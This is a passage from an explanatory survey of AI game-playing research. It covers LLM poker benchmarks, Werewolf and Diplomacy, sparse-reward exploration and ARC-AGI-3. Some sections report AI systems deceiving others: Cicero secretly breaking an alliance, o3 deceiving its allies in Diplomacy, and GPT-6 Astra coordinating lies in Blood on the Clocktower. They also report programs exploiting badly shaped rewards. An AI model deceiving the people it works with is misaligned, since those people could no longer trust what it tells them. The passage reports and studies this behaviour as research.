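| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules without a language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The figures are in bb/100, with one standard error. GPT-5.5 alone lost as much as the rules alone, and the two combined lost less than half as much. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain, because it is slightly larger than its standard error of about 7.

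Li and colleagues describe PokerSkill as needing no training and no solver (a program that calculates equilibrium strategies). PokerSkill doesn't run a solver during play, but human experts wrote its rules using what they had learned from studying solvers' strategies. The score of −5.7 therefore reflects both GPT-5.5's ability and a good deal of human poker knowledge.

Plomecka and colleagues give Game Arena poker ratings for models released since then, based on data up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra is rated 439 and GPT-5.5 is rated 412, which implies that GPT-6 Astra would win about 54% of their matches. These ratings come from games between language models, so they do not measure how much GPT-6 Astra would lose to a near-equilibrium program.

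### Results against other opponents

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICLR, tested eight older language models against several kinds of poker program. Each pairing played 100 games, half with the seats swapped. In Leduc poker, all eight models lost to a program trained with a version of CFR, but some beat programs that had learned by other methods. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 60.5 chips from one of these and lost 24 to the CFR program.

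One hundred games is too few to separate skill from luck in the closer results. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 3.5 chips per game in Leduc poker, which implies about 35 chips for a 100-game total. GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 chips to the CFR program, which could be bad luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the 114 chips lost by Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model.

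Lin and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning and found three common faults:

- Models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out the odds.
- They misjudged basic facts. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand, although it wins about 60% of the time.
- They did not always follow their own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B decided that it should fold a ten and a three, and then raised.

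The second and third faults could cause value mistakes, which no amount of skilful bluffing would fix.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, scores nine separate skills, including bluffing, bet sizing, reading opponents and varying one's play. Seven language models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands at the same table. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730, but came fifth when the nine scores were averaged. Grok 4 had the highest average and came second in chips.

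Singla and colleagues conclude that ranking models by a single number misrepresents their abilities. The average of these nine scores may instead be a poor measure of poker skill. The chip totals are also uncertain. Based on the variation between tournaments, Claude's total has a standard error of about 5,100 chips, so its win is unlikely to be luck. Grok 4's gain of 3,705 chips is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3,200.

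Grok 4's results depend heavily on its opponents. It lost about twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro did against GTO Wizard AI, but it came third in Game Arena's ten-model poker tournament, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview came eighth. Each pair played 20,000 hands, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Grok 4 may be better at exploiting weak players, which would help less against GTO Wizard AI because it plays close to equilibrium and has few weaknesses. The conditions also differed, because Game Arena's models started each hand with half as many chips and could see the earlier hands of the match, including the opponent's cards.

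## What changes with simultaneous moves, more players and talk?

The coin game with the cups is a version of matching pennies, in which Ann and Ben each show a coin and Ben wins if the coins match. The table gives Ben's result in dollars.

| | Ann shows heads | Ann shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ben shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Ben shows tails | −1 | +1 |

If Ben sees Ann's coin first, as with the glass cup, he copies it and the game is worth 1 dollar to him. Neither player gains from choosing at random.

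Now suppose they show their coins at the same moment. If Ann shows heads with probability *p*, Ben earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, by showing heads and 1 − 2*p* by showing tails. One of these is positive unless *p* is 1/2, so Ann has to toss her coin to keep Ben from profiting on average. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so the game is worth 0 to each of them. Seeing Ann's coin first is therefore worth a dollar a game to Ben.

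John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value that both players can secure on average by randomising their choices. In some simultaneous games, players don't need to randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, betraying gives a player a better result whatever the other player does.

### Turning simultaneous moves into hidden ones

A game tree shows one move at a time, so theorists treat a simultaneous game as a turn-based one with a hidden move. In the tree for matching pennies, Ann chooses heads or tails first, and Ben chooses without seeing her coin. Ben could equally go first, because neither player learns anything before choosing. Ben's information set contains two positions, one for each choice Ann could have made, so the game has imperfect information even though nothing else is hidden.

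In Colonel Blotto, an extreme case, two players each divide 10 units among three battlefields at the same time, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. The only thing hidden from each player is the other's current choice. An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, count only two in this game, one per player, although each player has 66 possible moves.

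*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) does the reverse, turning sequential games into simultaneous ones by giving the waiting player a dummy move. Chess written this way would still have perfect information, because the waiting player has only one option and the opponent knows what it is. Simultaneous moves create imperfect information only when at least two players have more than one option.

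### Goofspiel

In Goofspiel, two players each hold cards numbered 1 to *n*. Prize cards, also numbered 1 to *n*, appear one at a time, and both players bid a card for each prize. The higher bid wins the prize, and nobody gets it if the bids are equal. In the standard version, players see each other's bids after every round. In the limited-information version, they learn only the result.

| Cards per player | Information states, standard version | Information states, limited information |
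|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114 | 90 |
| 4 | 6,056 | 3,608 |
| 5 | 347,810 | 236,450 |

The version that reveals less has fewer states because, as Li and colleagues explain, more histories look the same to a player who sees less. The three-card game is small enough to check by hand. Before the first bid, a player can be in three states, one for each possible prize. Before the second bid, there are six possible orders for the first two prizes and nine possible pairs of first bids, which makes 54 states. The last bid is forced, so the total is 57 states per player, or 114 for both.

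With limited information, a player who bid 3 and won cannot tell whether the opponent bid 1 or 2, and a player who bid 1 and lost cannot tell whether the opponent bid 2 or 3. Each player can therefore distinguish only seven results among the nine pairs of bids, which gives 3 + 6 × 7 = 45 information states per player, or 90 in total. The number of information states measures how many situations a strategy must cover, not how much is hidden in each one.

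The limited version has fewer states but is no simpler to analyse. In the standard version, everything is public again after each round, so a program can work backwards from the end as in chess, except that it solves a small payoff table for each round instead of picking the single best move. In the limited version, players don't know which cards their opponent has left, so the program cannot solve each round separately.

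### StarCraft II

A real-time game is a simultaneous game with very short turns. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. The game updates about 22 times a second, and players can give orders without seeing those their opponent is giving. They also see only the areas near their own units and buildings.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's Grandmaster league in 2019, ahead of 99.8% of ranked human players. Ordinary self-play tended to cycle through the same strategies, so DeepMind kept older versions as opponents and trained other programs solely to find AlphaStar's weaknesses.

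Language models are too slow to choose every action at this speed. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) avoided the problem by asking each model to write a program that plays without it. Each model started with an empty file and was not told of any time limit, although some sessions hit one. The finished program then played 16 games with maps and random seeds that the model had not seen.

Against Elite, the strongest built-in opponent that plays fairly, programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, and those written by Claude Fable 5 won 59% on average. Three programs written by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games. Against Cheater: Insane, which sees the whole map and gathers resources faster, Fable 5's programs won no games, while Astra's won 16, 5 and 12.

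Hidden information caused one program to almost run out of time before winning a game. It had no record of the enemy's buildings, and its army was wandering around. The model that wrote the program added a systematic search of the map, and the new version won the same scenario in 67% less time.

The programs that Astra developed against the Elite difficulty level won at most one of six games at the harder Cheater: Insane level. The best program it developed against Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. None of these opponents were people, so the results cannot be compared with AlphaStar's.

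*JEV-Star* (2026) describes a different solution, in which GPT-6 plans and a faster component called JEV picks the actions, typically in 0.42 seconds. The system won four full games against the strongest fair built-in opponent, at an estimated cost of $3.71 per game.

### Pokémon battles

Pokémon battles also have simultaneous moves, but players have time to think. In the official doubles format, each player brings six Pokémon, secretly chooses four, and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose actions for the two on the field before seeing what the other will do.

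A simplified turn shows why they need to mix. Suppose an attack gains 3 points against Pokémon A or 1 point against Pokémon B, and the defender can shield only one of them. If the attacker chooses A with probability *p*, the average gain is 1 − *p* when the defender shields A and 3*p* when the defender shields B. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, so the attacker should target A only a quarter of the time, because the defender should shield it three quarters of the time.

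A real turn is far larger, with roughly 100 combinations of actions for each player. Each of the 10,000 or so resulting pairs can lead to hundreds of outcomes, because damage is partly random. Yu's program in *PokaiTrainer* (2026) shortlists the promising actions, puts them in a payoff table and solves it with counterfactual regret minimisation.

The program won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against human players with an average rating of about 1320. By the Elo formula, that implies a rating of about 1380, within the program's usual range of 1350 to 1400. Its peak of 1492 put it in the top 500, so it was a good player but not a superhuman one. Both sides could see each other's teams, but not the exact strengths of each Pokémon or which four the opponent had chosen.

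Search mattered much more here than in DeepNash's Stratego games. Without it, Yu's neural network lost even to a simple search program with a hand-written scoring rule. According to Yu, the program also tended to bring the same four Pokémon, and this was the first thing opponents worked out in a best-of-three match.

### When equilibrium play guarantees nothing

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Adding a third player removes this guarantee.

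Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each show a coin. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays a dollar to each of the other players. If all three match, nobody pays. Tossing the coins is an equilibrium, and each player then breaks even on average. But suppose Ann and Ben secretly agree to show the same side every time. Cara still tosses her coin, but she now differs from them half the time and loses an average of a dollar per game, even though the game is still zero-sum.

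Equilibrium play can still work well with more than two players, even though it no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Poker's rules forbid players to team up, which probably helped.

In games that are not zero-sum, players may also need to agree on one of several equilibria. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. They will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

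Scores are also harder to interpret. In Game Arena's Bargaining game, two models divide items that they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. For their combined ranking, Plomecka and colleagues reduce each game to a win, a draw or a loss. A model therefore gets no extra credit for a deal that benefits both sides, even though the two models share an interest in reaching one.

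### Hanabi and unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players cannot see their own cards and try to play them in order, for a maximum score of 25. They can share information only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. Good players make each hint convey more than its literal meaning. For example, a group might agree that a hint about one card also means "play it now".

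Programs that learn by self-play invent conventions like this, which separately trained partners do not know. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues at Facebook found that copies of a program that had trained together scored nearly 24, but programs from separate training runs averaged only about 2.5 when paired. The researchers then shuffled the colours differently for each partner during training, so that the programs could not rely on a convention such as "red means discard". The average score between separately trained programs rose to about 15.

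A high score in Hanabi can therefore reflect a private code. The same concern applies to Game Arena's two team games, because each team consists of copies of one model.

### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy combines simultaneous moves, seven players and negotiation. The players represent European powers before the First World War. They talk in private, write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal all the orders at once. Armies need each other's support to advance, but players can break their promises. A single power has up to about 10²⁴ possible sets of orders, so programs have searched only a few dozen at a time.

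In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program by self-play on the version without talk. It was superhuman with two players, but with seven it scored below average when the other six were programs that had learned from human games. One of those programs did even worse among six copies of the self-play program. Each program was strong among players that played the way it did, much like the Hanabi programs.

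Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, dealt with this by staying close to human play. It worked in three stages:

1. It predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It planned its orders, with a penalty for moving too far from what humans would do. DeepNash used a similar penalty, but its reference was its own earlier strategy.
3. A language model wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed those that made no sense or gave too much away.

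In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Later researchers disputed how much of this success came from talking. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games in 2024 and found Cicero was better than humans at tactics but worse at persuasion. Meta had said Cicero was largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which it promised to support England while conspiring with Germany to attack. In 2025 the media company Every ran games between general language models, and OpenAI's o3 did best, partly by deceiving its allies.

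### Werewolf on Game Arena

Game Arena's version of Werewolf has eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a doctor. Only the werewolves know who is on their side. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor protects one player, and the seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors debate in ordinary language and vote on whom to remove. The villagers' side wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win if they make up half of the surviving players.

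Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested whether the rules were balanced by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight parts. Under the standard rules, the villagers' side won 73.4% of 500 games. The seer could announce its role, and the doctor could protect it every night. The researchers then stopped the doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, made tied votes remove nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting, which reduced the villagers' share of wins to 56.7%.

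Some roles win more often than others, so a model's simple win rate partly depends on which roles it was given. The rating method uses a hypothetical contest in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the role that best separates the two models. A model's rating is roughly the difference, in percentage points, between its win rate and that of the models selected in this contest when they play the same role. A score near zero is good, because the contest tends to select strong models.

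Eight models played 31,472 games. The last two columns rank the same eight models by their results in Game Arena's poker and chess tests.

| Model | Werewolf rating | Poker rank | Chess rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | 7 | 5 |
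| Grok 4 | −5.28 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | 8 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the seer, who must pass on secret knowledge without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved a team in every role, no matter which model it replaced.

Simpler measures, such as voting success, were less useful. Nearly every model voted successfully almost all the time because the players usually settled on a target during the debate, so a vote shows little about what a model worked out for itself. Small tests can also mislead, since random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circular patterns like the one in rock, paper, scissors on average, while the full results contained none.

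### Do poker and Werewolf belong together?

Poker and Werewolf both have imperfect information, and in both, chance deals each player a secret. To a game theorist, a player's role in Werewolf is much like a hand in poker. The games differ in how the other players learn about that secret.

In two-player poker, players learn from each other's bets, which cost money. Talk would make no difference between good players, because anything that helps one hurts the other, so the listener should ignore it. In Werewolf, the listener may be on the speaker's side, so claims are worth considering even though players can lie freely. Players can also say anything, so a program cannot list every possible move as it can in Kuhn poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium impossible to compute in practice.

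Werewolf and poker also seem to test different skills. The rank correlation between them in the table is only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the models finished in the same order. Between Werewolf and chess, which has no hidden information, it is 0.62. Eight models are too few to show that Werewolf is really closer to chess, but the results show little sign of a shared skill at handling hidden information. "Imperfect information" is an accurate label for both Werewolf and poker, but a test report also needs to state the number of players, which players share interests and whether they can talk.

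### Deception as a test subject

Kelly presents Werewolf as a safe way to study deception, since there are no real victims and the separate ratings for each role measure both how well a model lies and how well it detects lies. But the rules require werewolves to deceive, so a good score shows that a model can deceive when asked and is little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

Newer models can coordinate elaborate lies. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf, with each team made up of copies of a single model. In one game, GPT-6 Astra controlled the evil team. Its leader pretended to be an investigator and accused a teammate, who had privately suggested the plan and was willing to be executed. When a good player confirmed that the dead teammate had been evil, the others trusted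 the leader, and the evil team won. Astra was the best model tested, and its rating implies it would beat Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, in about 92% of games. Copies of one model may follow each other's hints more easily than a mixed team would.

Training on games like these can also improve the skills they measure. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three social games that involve hidden roles and teamwork. Its win rate against a much larger model rose from 33% to 81% in those games, and from 39% to 54% in three games it had not trained on. Better prompts and similar methods added only about 6 percentage points. A win rate depends on lying, spotting lies and working with teammates, so a developer who used such games for training would need to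 test separately whether the model had become a better liar.

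## Where do sparse-reward puzzles fit, and why are they hard?

"Sparse reward" became a category of game because reinforcement learning programs kept failing at certain games. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari 2600 video games from the screen and the score, and played many of them about as well as a professional games tester. But it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). That many frames is more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

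In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no reward until they pick up a key. To reach it, they have to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder.

DQN explored using a rule called ε-greedy, which usually chose the move it rated highest but, with a small probability ε, moved at random. Until a program has received a reward, its ratings don't reflect which moves are better, so DQN was in effect wandering. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) points out that people don't explore this way, because each of their moves tends to follow from the one before.

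### A chain of twenty choices

Suppose a puzzle consists of 20 choices between left and right. Only one option is correct each time, any error sends the player back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. A player who guesses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so reaching the goal takes about a million attempts on average.

If the player instead gets a signal after each correct choice and remembers that choice, each one takes two guesses on average, so all 20 take about 40. The player also has to repeat the known choices after every error, which adds about 190 moves. Doubling the chain to 40 choices would raise the number of guesses to about 80 with the signal, and the number of attempts to about a trillion without it.

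A player who notices being sent back to the start knows that the last choice was wrong, even without a reward. A program that learns only from reward can't use this information, because every failed attempt earns a total of 0.

### Which Atari games are hard to explore?

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) classifies Atari games as easy if ε-greedy exploration is enough to find a high-scoring strategy and hard if it isn't. It then divides the easy games by how the program gets its score and the hard games by how often they give rewards.

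| Exploration | Subgroup | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The program plays the game as intended | Boxing, Enduro, River Raid, Skiing and others |
| Easy | The program finds a way to score without pursuing the game's objective | Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham, Up n Down |
| Hard | Dense reward | Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor, Zaxxon |
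| Hard | Sparse reward | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

More of the hard games have dense rewards than sparse ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a program earns points for every dot but can collect dots for a long time without finding a very good strategy.

Bellemare and colleagues call their classification rough, and their results show why. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. DQN averaged about 31 points after 200 million frames, while A3C, another DeepMind learning program, scored 0. Both faced the same sparse rewards, so the game's difficulty depended on the program. Skiing is on the easy list, but A3C and DQN both did little or no better than random play. The game adds the penalties for missed gates only at the end of a run, so a program has trouble connecting them to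 the moves that caused them.

### Rewarding a program for finding something new

One remedy is to give the program a bonus for reaching positions it has rarely seen. If it has visited a position *N* times, the bonus might be proportional to 1/√*N*. This works in a small maze, but in a video game almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so nearly every count would be zero.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that treats similar screens as related:

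1. A statistical model estimates the probability ρ of the current screen, given all the screens so far.
2. The model learns from this screen and estimates its probability again, giving ρ′.
3. The program calculates a "pseudo-count", N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).
4. It adds a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to the game's reward.

Seeing a familiar screen once more barely changes its probability, so ρ′ − ρ is small and the pseudo-count is large. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

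After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a version of DQN with this bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while one without it had visited two. The version with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 by 100 million frames.

The bonus helped less in some other sparse-reward games. When Bellemare and colleagues added it to A3C, the average score stayed at 0 in Venture and fell from −9 to −156 in Pitfall!, though it rose from 0 to 27 in Freeway. The training set-up also affected scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, A3C with the bonus averaged 143 when the training software treated each lost life as the end of a game, and 1,127 when it did not.

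In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers. It predicts well for screens like the ones it has trained on and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so the program uses the size of the error as a bonus reward for exploring. This method averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

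An older approach rewarded the program whenever it failed to predict what would happen next. Such a program could get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it would never learn to predict the next image. Random network distillation reduces this problem because the prediction target depends only on the current screen.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests a method that rewards a program when its predictions improve. Static produces little reward because the predictions never get better. The method made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. A third method, Never Give Up, scored nothing in 50 million steps, but DeepMind had originally trained it for about 35 billion frames, so this trial was too short to judge it.

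### Returning to a promising place first

A novelty bonus fades as a program revisits a place. Suppose a program reaches a door, turns back and spends a long time elsewhere. By then the route to the door no longer earns a bonus, so the program may never return to explore what is behind it. Even if it tries, its random moves may kill it on the way.

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. The first phase works as follows:

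1. Shrink each screen to a coarse picture, so that similar screens count as the same place.
2. Save the state of the game at each new place, along with the route that led there.
3. Choose a saved place, favouring those the program has rarely visited, and reload the game from there.
4. Make random moves and save any new places, or better routes to old ones.
5. Repeat from step 3.

In the chain of 20 choices, Go-Explore could save its place after each correct choice. It would need about 40 guesses and wouldn't have to repeat the choices it had already got right.

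The first phase produces a fixed list of moves, which works only if the game behaves identically every time. Testers usually add randomness to prevent that, commonly by making the game ignore the player's new move a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. The second phase therefore trains a neural network to follow the route despite this randomness. Training starts near the end of the route, where a reward is close, and the starting point gradually moves back toward the beginning.

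*Go-Explore* (2019) reports an average of 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers gave the program information such as the character's position, the room number and the keys it held, the average rose to 666,474. The best run scored over 18 million and completed 1,441 levels, though the game has only three different levels and repeats the third indefinitely.

Reloading a saved game is a big advantage that a robot in the real world could not have, but it does not explain the whole result. Monte Carlo tree search can also try moves from saved positions, yet it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge because there were too many possibilities to search.

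*First return, then explore* (2020) includes a version of Go-Explore that learns to return to a place by playing its way there. Dying was often the quickest way past a hazard or back to a room's entrance, and the program learned to use it, so it frequently reached the treasure room at the end of a level with no lives left. A bug in the test software stops a player on its last life from reaching the next level, so the researchers ended each game at the first death.

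### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Another remedy is reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way, but badly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

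F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential of each square in a maze is minus its distance from the exit. A step towards the exit earns 1 point, a step away loses 1, and a loop back to the same square earns nothing overall. A program that starts 10 steps from the exit collects exactly 10 extra points by the time it gets out, whatever route it takes.

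In the general proof, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, so the discounted extra rewards over a whole game add up to γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*_T is the last. If the potential is zero wherever the game can end, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). This is the same for every policy from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other form of shaping based on the same states and moves changes the best policy in at least one game.

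The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In a maze where the straight line to the exit leads into a dead end, a potential based on straight-line distance would draw the program into the dead end. The theorem doesn't cover novelty bonuses, because they shrink each time the program repeats the same move.

### Where Montezuma's Revenge stands now

| Year | Program | Average score | Extra help |
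|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 0 | None |
| 2016 | DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 | Novelty bonus |
| 2018 | Random network distillation | 8,152 | Novelty bonus |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | 43,763 | Saved games |
| 2019 | Go-Explore with game knowledge | 666,474 | Saved games, position, room, keys |

*First return, then explore* reports that Go-Explore can substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The researchers first had to repair the test software, which treated a score above 1 million as a reward of minus 1 million.

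Specialised programs have therefore beaten people at the game, but they need far more practice than people do. DQN with pseudo-counts needed about 230 hours of play to reach 15 rooms, and the later programs in the table trained for longer.

There is less evidence about language models. *Atari-GPT* (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o by showing them the screen and asking for each move. They averaged between 10% and 25% of human performance across seven Atari games. These models are now old, and an average over seven games cannot show how any model would do at Montezuma's Revenge.

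Newer systems often have a language model write a program that plays the game. In *Code to Control* (2026), such programs beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on all six Atari games tested, but PPO was trained for only 100,000 steps, which is very little for Atari. In Pong, one revision improved the score from −8 to +18, close to the 18.2 that A3C averaged after 200 million frames in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments. But Pong gives a point after every rally. *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes a similar approach, in which a coding agent watches replays, examines failures and edits the program. This might suit Montezuma's Revenge, since a replay shows where the character died even if the score is 0, but good results on games with frequent points do not show that it would work.

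### Why self-play helps in chess and Go

A chess program rewarded only for the result of the game also has sparse reward. AlphaZero still learned without novelty bonuses because it played against itself. At the start, its opponent was as weak as it was, so some games ended in a win. In Go, the usual scoring rules give the second player an extra half point to prevent ties, so every finished game has a winner. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and it keeps getting a mixture of wins and losses to learn from.

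A puzzle's difficulty does not adjust to the player's skill, so a program that starts as a beginner may play for a long time without a success to learn from.

Self-play removes the difficulty of sparse rewards only if weak players can finish a game, so the Generals.io agent started training with the two bases close together. A puzzle designer can similarly provide easy levels first. Whether a beginner sometimes succeeds therefore matters more than the number of players.

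### Sokoban and Montezuma's Revenge

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Nothing is hidden or random, and the player knows the rules. If the only reward is for finishing, Sokoban is a sparse-reward puzzle with perfect information.

A program given the rules of Sokoban doesn't need rewards to solve it. It can simulate moves without making them, detect when a level is finished, and reject any plan that traps a box. Sokoban is still hard because there are so many possible plans. The first level of a standard set of 90 takes 97 pushes, and one bad early push can make a level impossible. In 2020 Yaron Shoham and Jonathan Schaeffer described the first program to solve all 90.

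A reinforcement learning program that starts without this knowledge usually gets extra rewards. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind gave a program 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step. The rewards for single boxes nearly fit Ng and colleagues' condition, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. In some levels the program has to push a box off a target, but it gets the lost point back later. The rewards don't fit the condition when a game ends unsolved, because the program keeps the points for boxes already in place.

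In Montezuma's Revenge, a new player also has to discover how the game works, such as that keys open doors and that falling too far is fatal. The sparse-reward label therefore covers both planning in Sokoban and discovery in Montezuma's Revenge, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

### What a player already knows

Most people guess what a key is for before they pick it up. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much such guesses matter in a simple video game. They redrew the game so that people could not recognise its ladders, keys and enemies, but kept the rules and rewards the same. People took more than twenty minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with about two minutes for the original.

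The chain of 20 choices shows why knowledge has such a large effect. Suppose a player has a hunch about each choice but gets no signal until the end and does not learn between attempts.

| Chance that each choice is right | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 91 million |
| 50% | 1 million |
| 60% | 27,000 |
| 70% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

The reward is equally sparse in every row, but a player who is right 90% of the time needs only eight attempts, while one whose guesses are slightly worse than chance needs far more attempts than a random player. Experience can mislead a player when a familiar-looking puzzle has unusual rules, so such a puzzle can be harder for an experienced player than for a beginner.

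Learning without such knowledge takes a lot of practice. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a program from scratch on Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration. The program reached 71% of the maximum reward after 20 billion steps, which would take more than 600 years at one step a second.

"Sparse reward" is a poor guide to how hard a language model will find a puzzle, because the model starts with a lot of knowledge about keys, doors and dungeons and can also learn from what it sees during play. If a game responds that a door is locked, the model can look for a key even though its score has not changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles come without instructions.

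*TextQuests* (2025) measured the effect of extra knowledge by comparing how far language models got through classic text adventures with and without clues.

| Model | Without clues | With clues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% |

Without clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini performed about the same. With clues, Gemini got much further than the other two, so the ability to use information is partly separate from the ability to find it. Even with clues, no model in the table got much past 60%, which suggests that discovering the solution was not the only difficulty. A model also has to keep track of where it is and what it has tried over a long game.

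Sparse reward can be a serious problem when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final result, a model that never solves a puzzle learns nothing. Prior knowledge helps by making an occasional success more likely, and even one success in a hundred attempts gives the training something to reinforce.

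## How did AI systems come to solve puzzles without instructions?

Players of Montezuma's Revenge and text adventures can guess what keys and doors are for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle new tasks, tried to remove such clues from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. No leading language model scored as much as 1% on it in March 2026, but one scored 100% in November.

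### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes games displayed on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning, and the only sign of success is that a level ends. Language models get a prompt saying they are playing a game and should try to win.

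Designers made all 135 games by hand. ARC Prize published 25 of them, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or conventions such as green for "go". In ls20, one of three games described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change it to match a target before delivering it.

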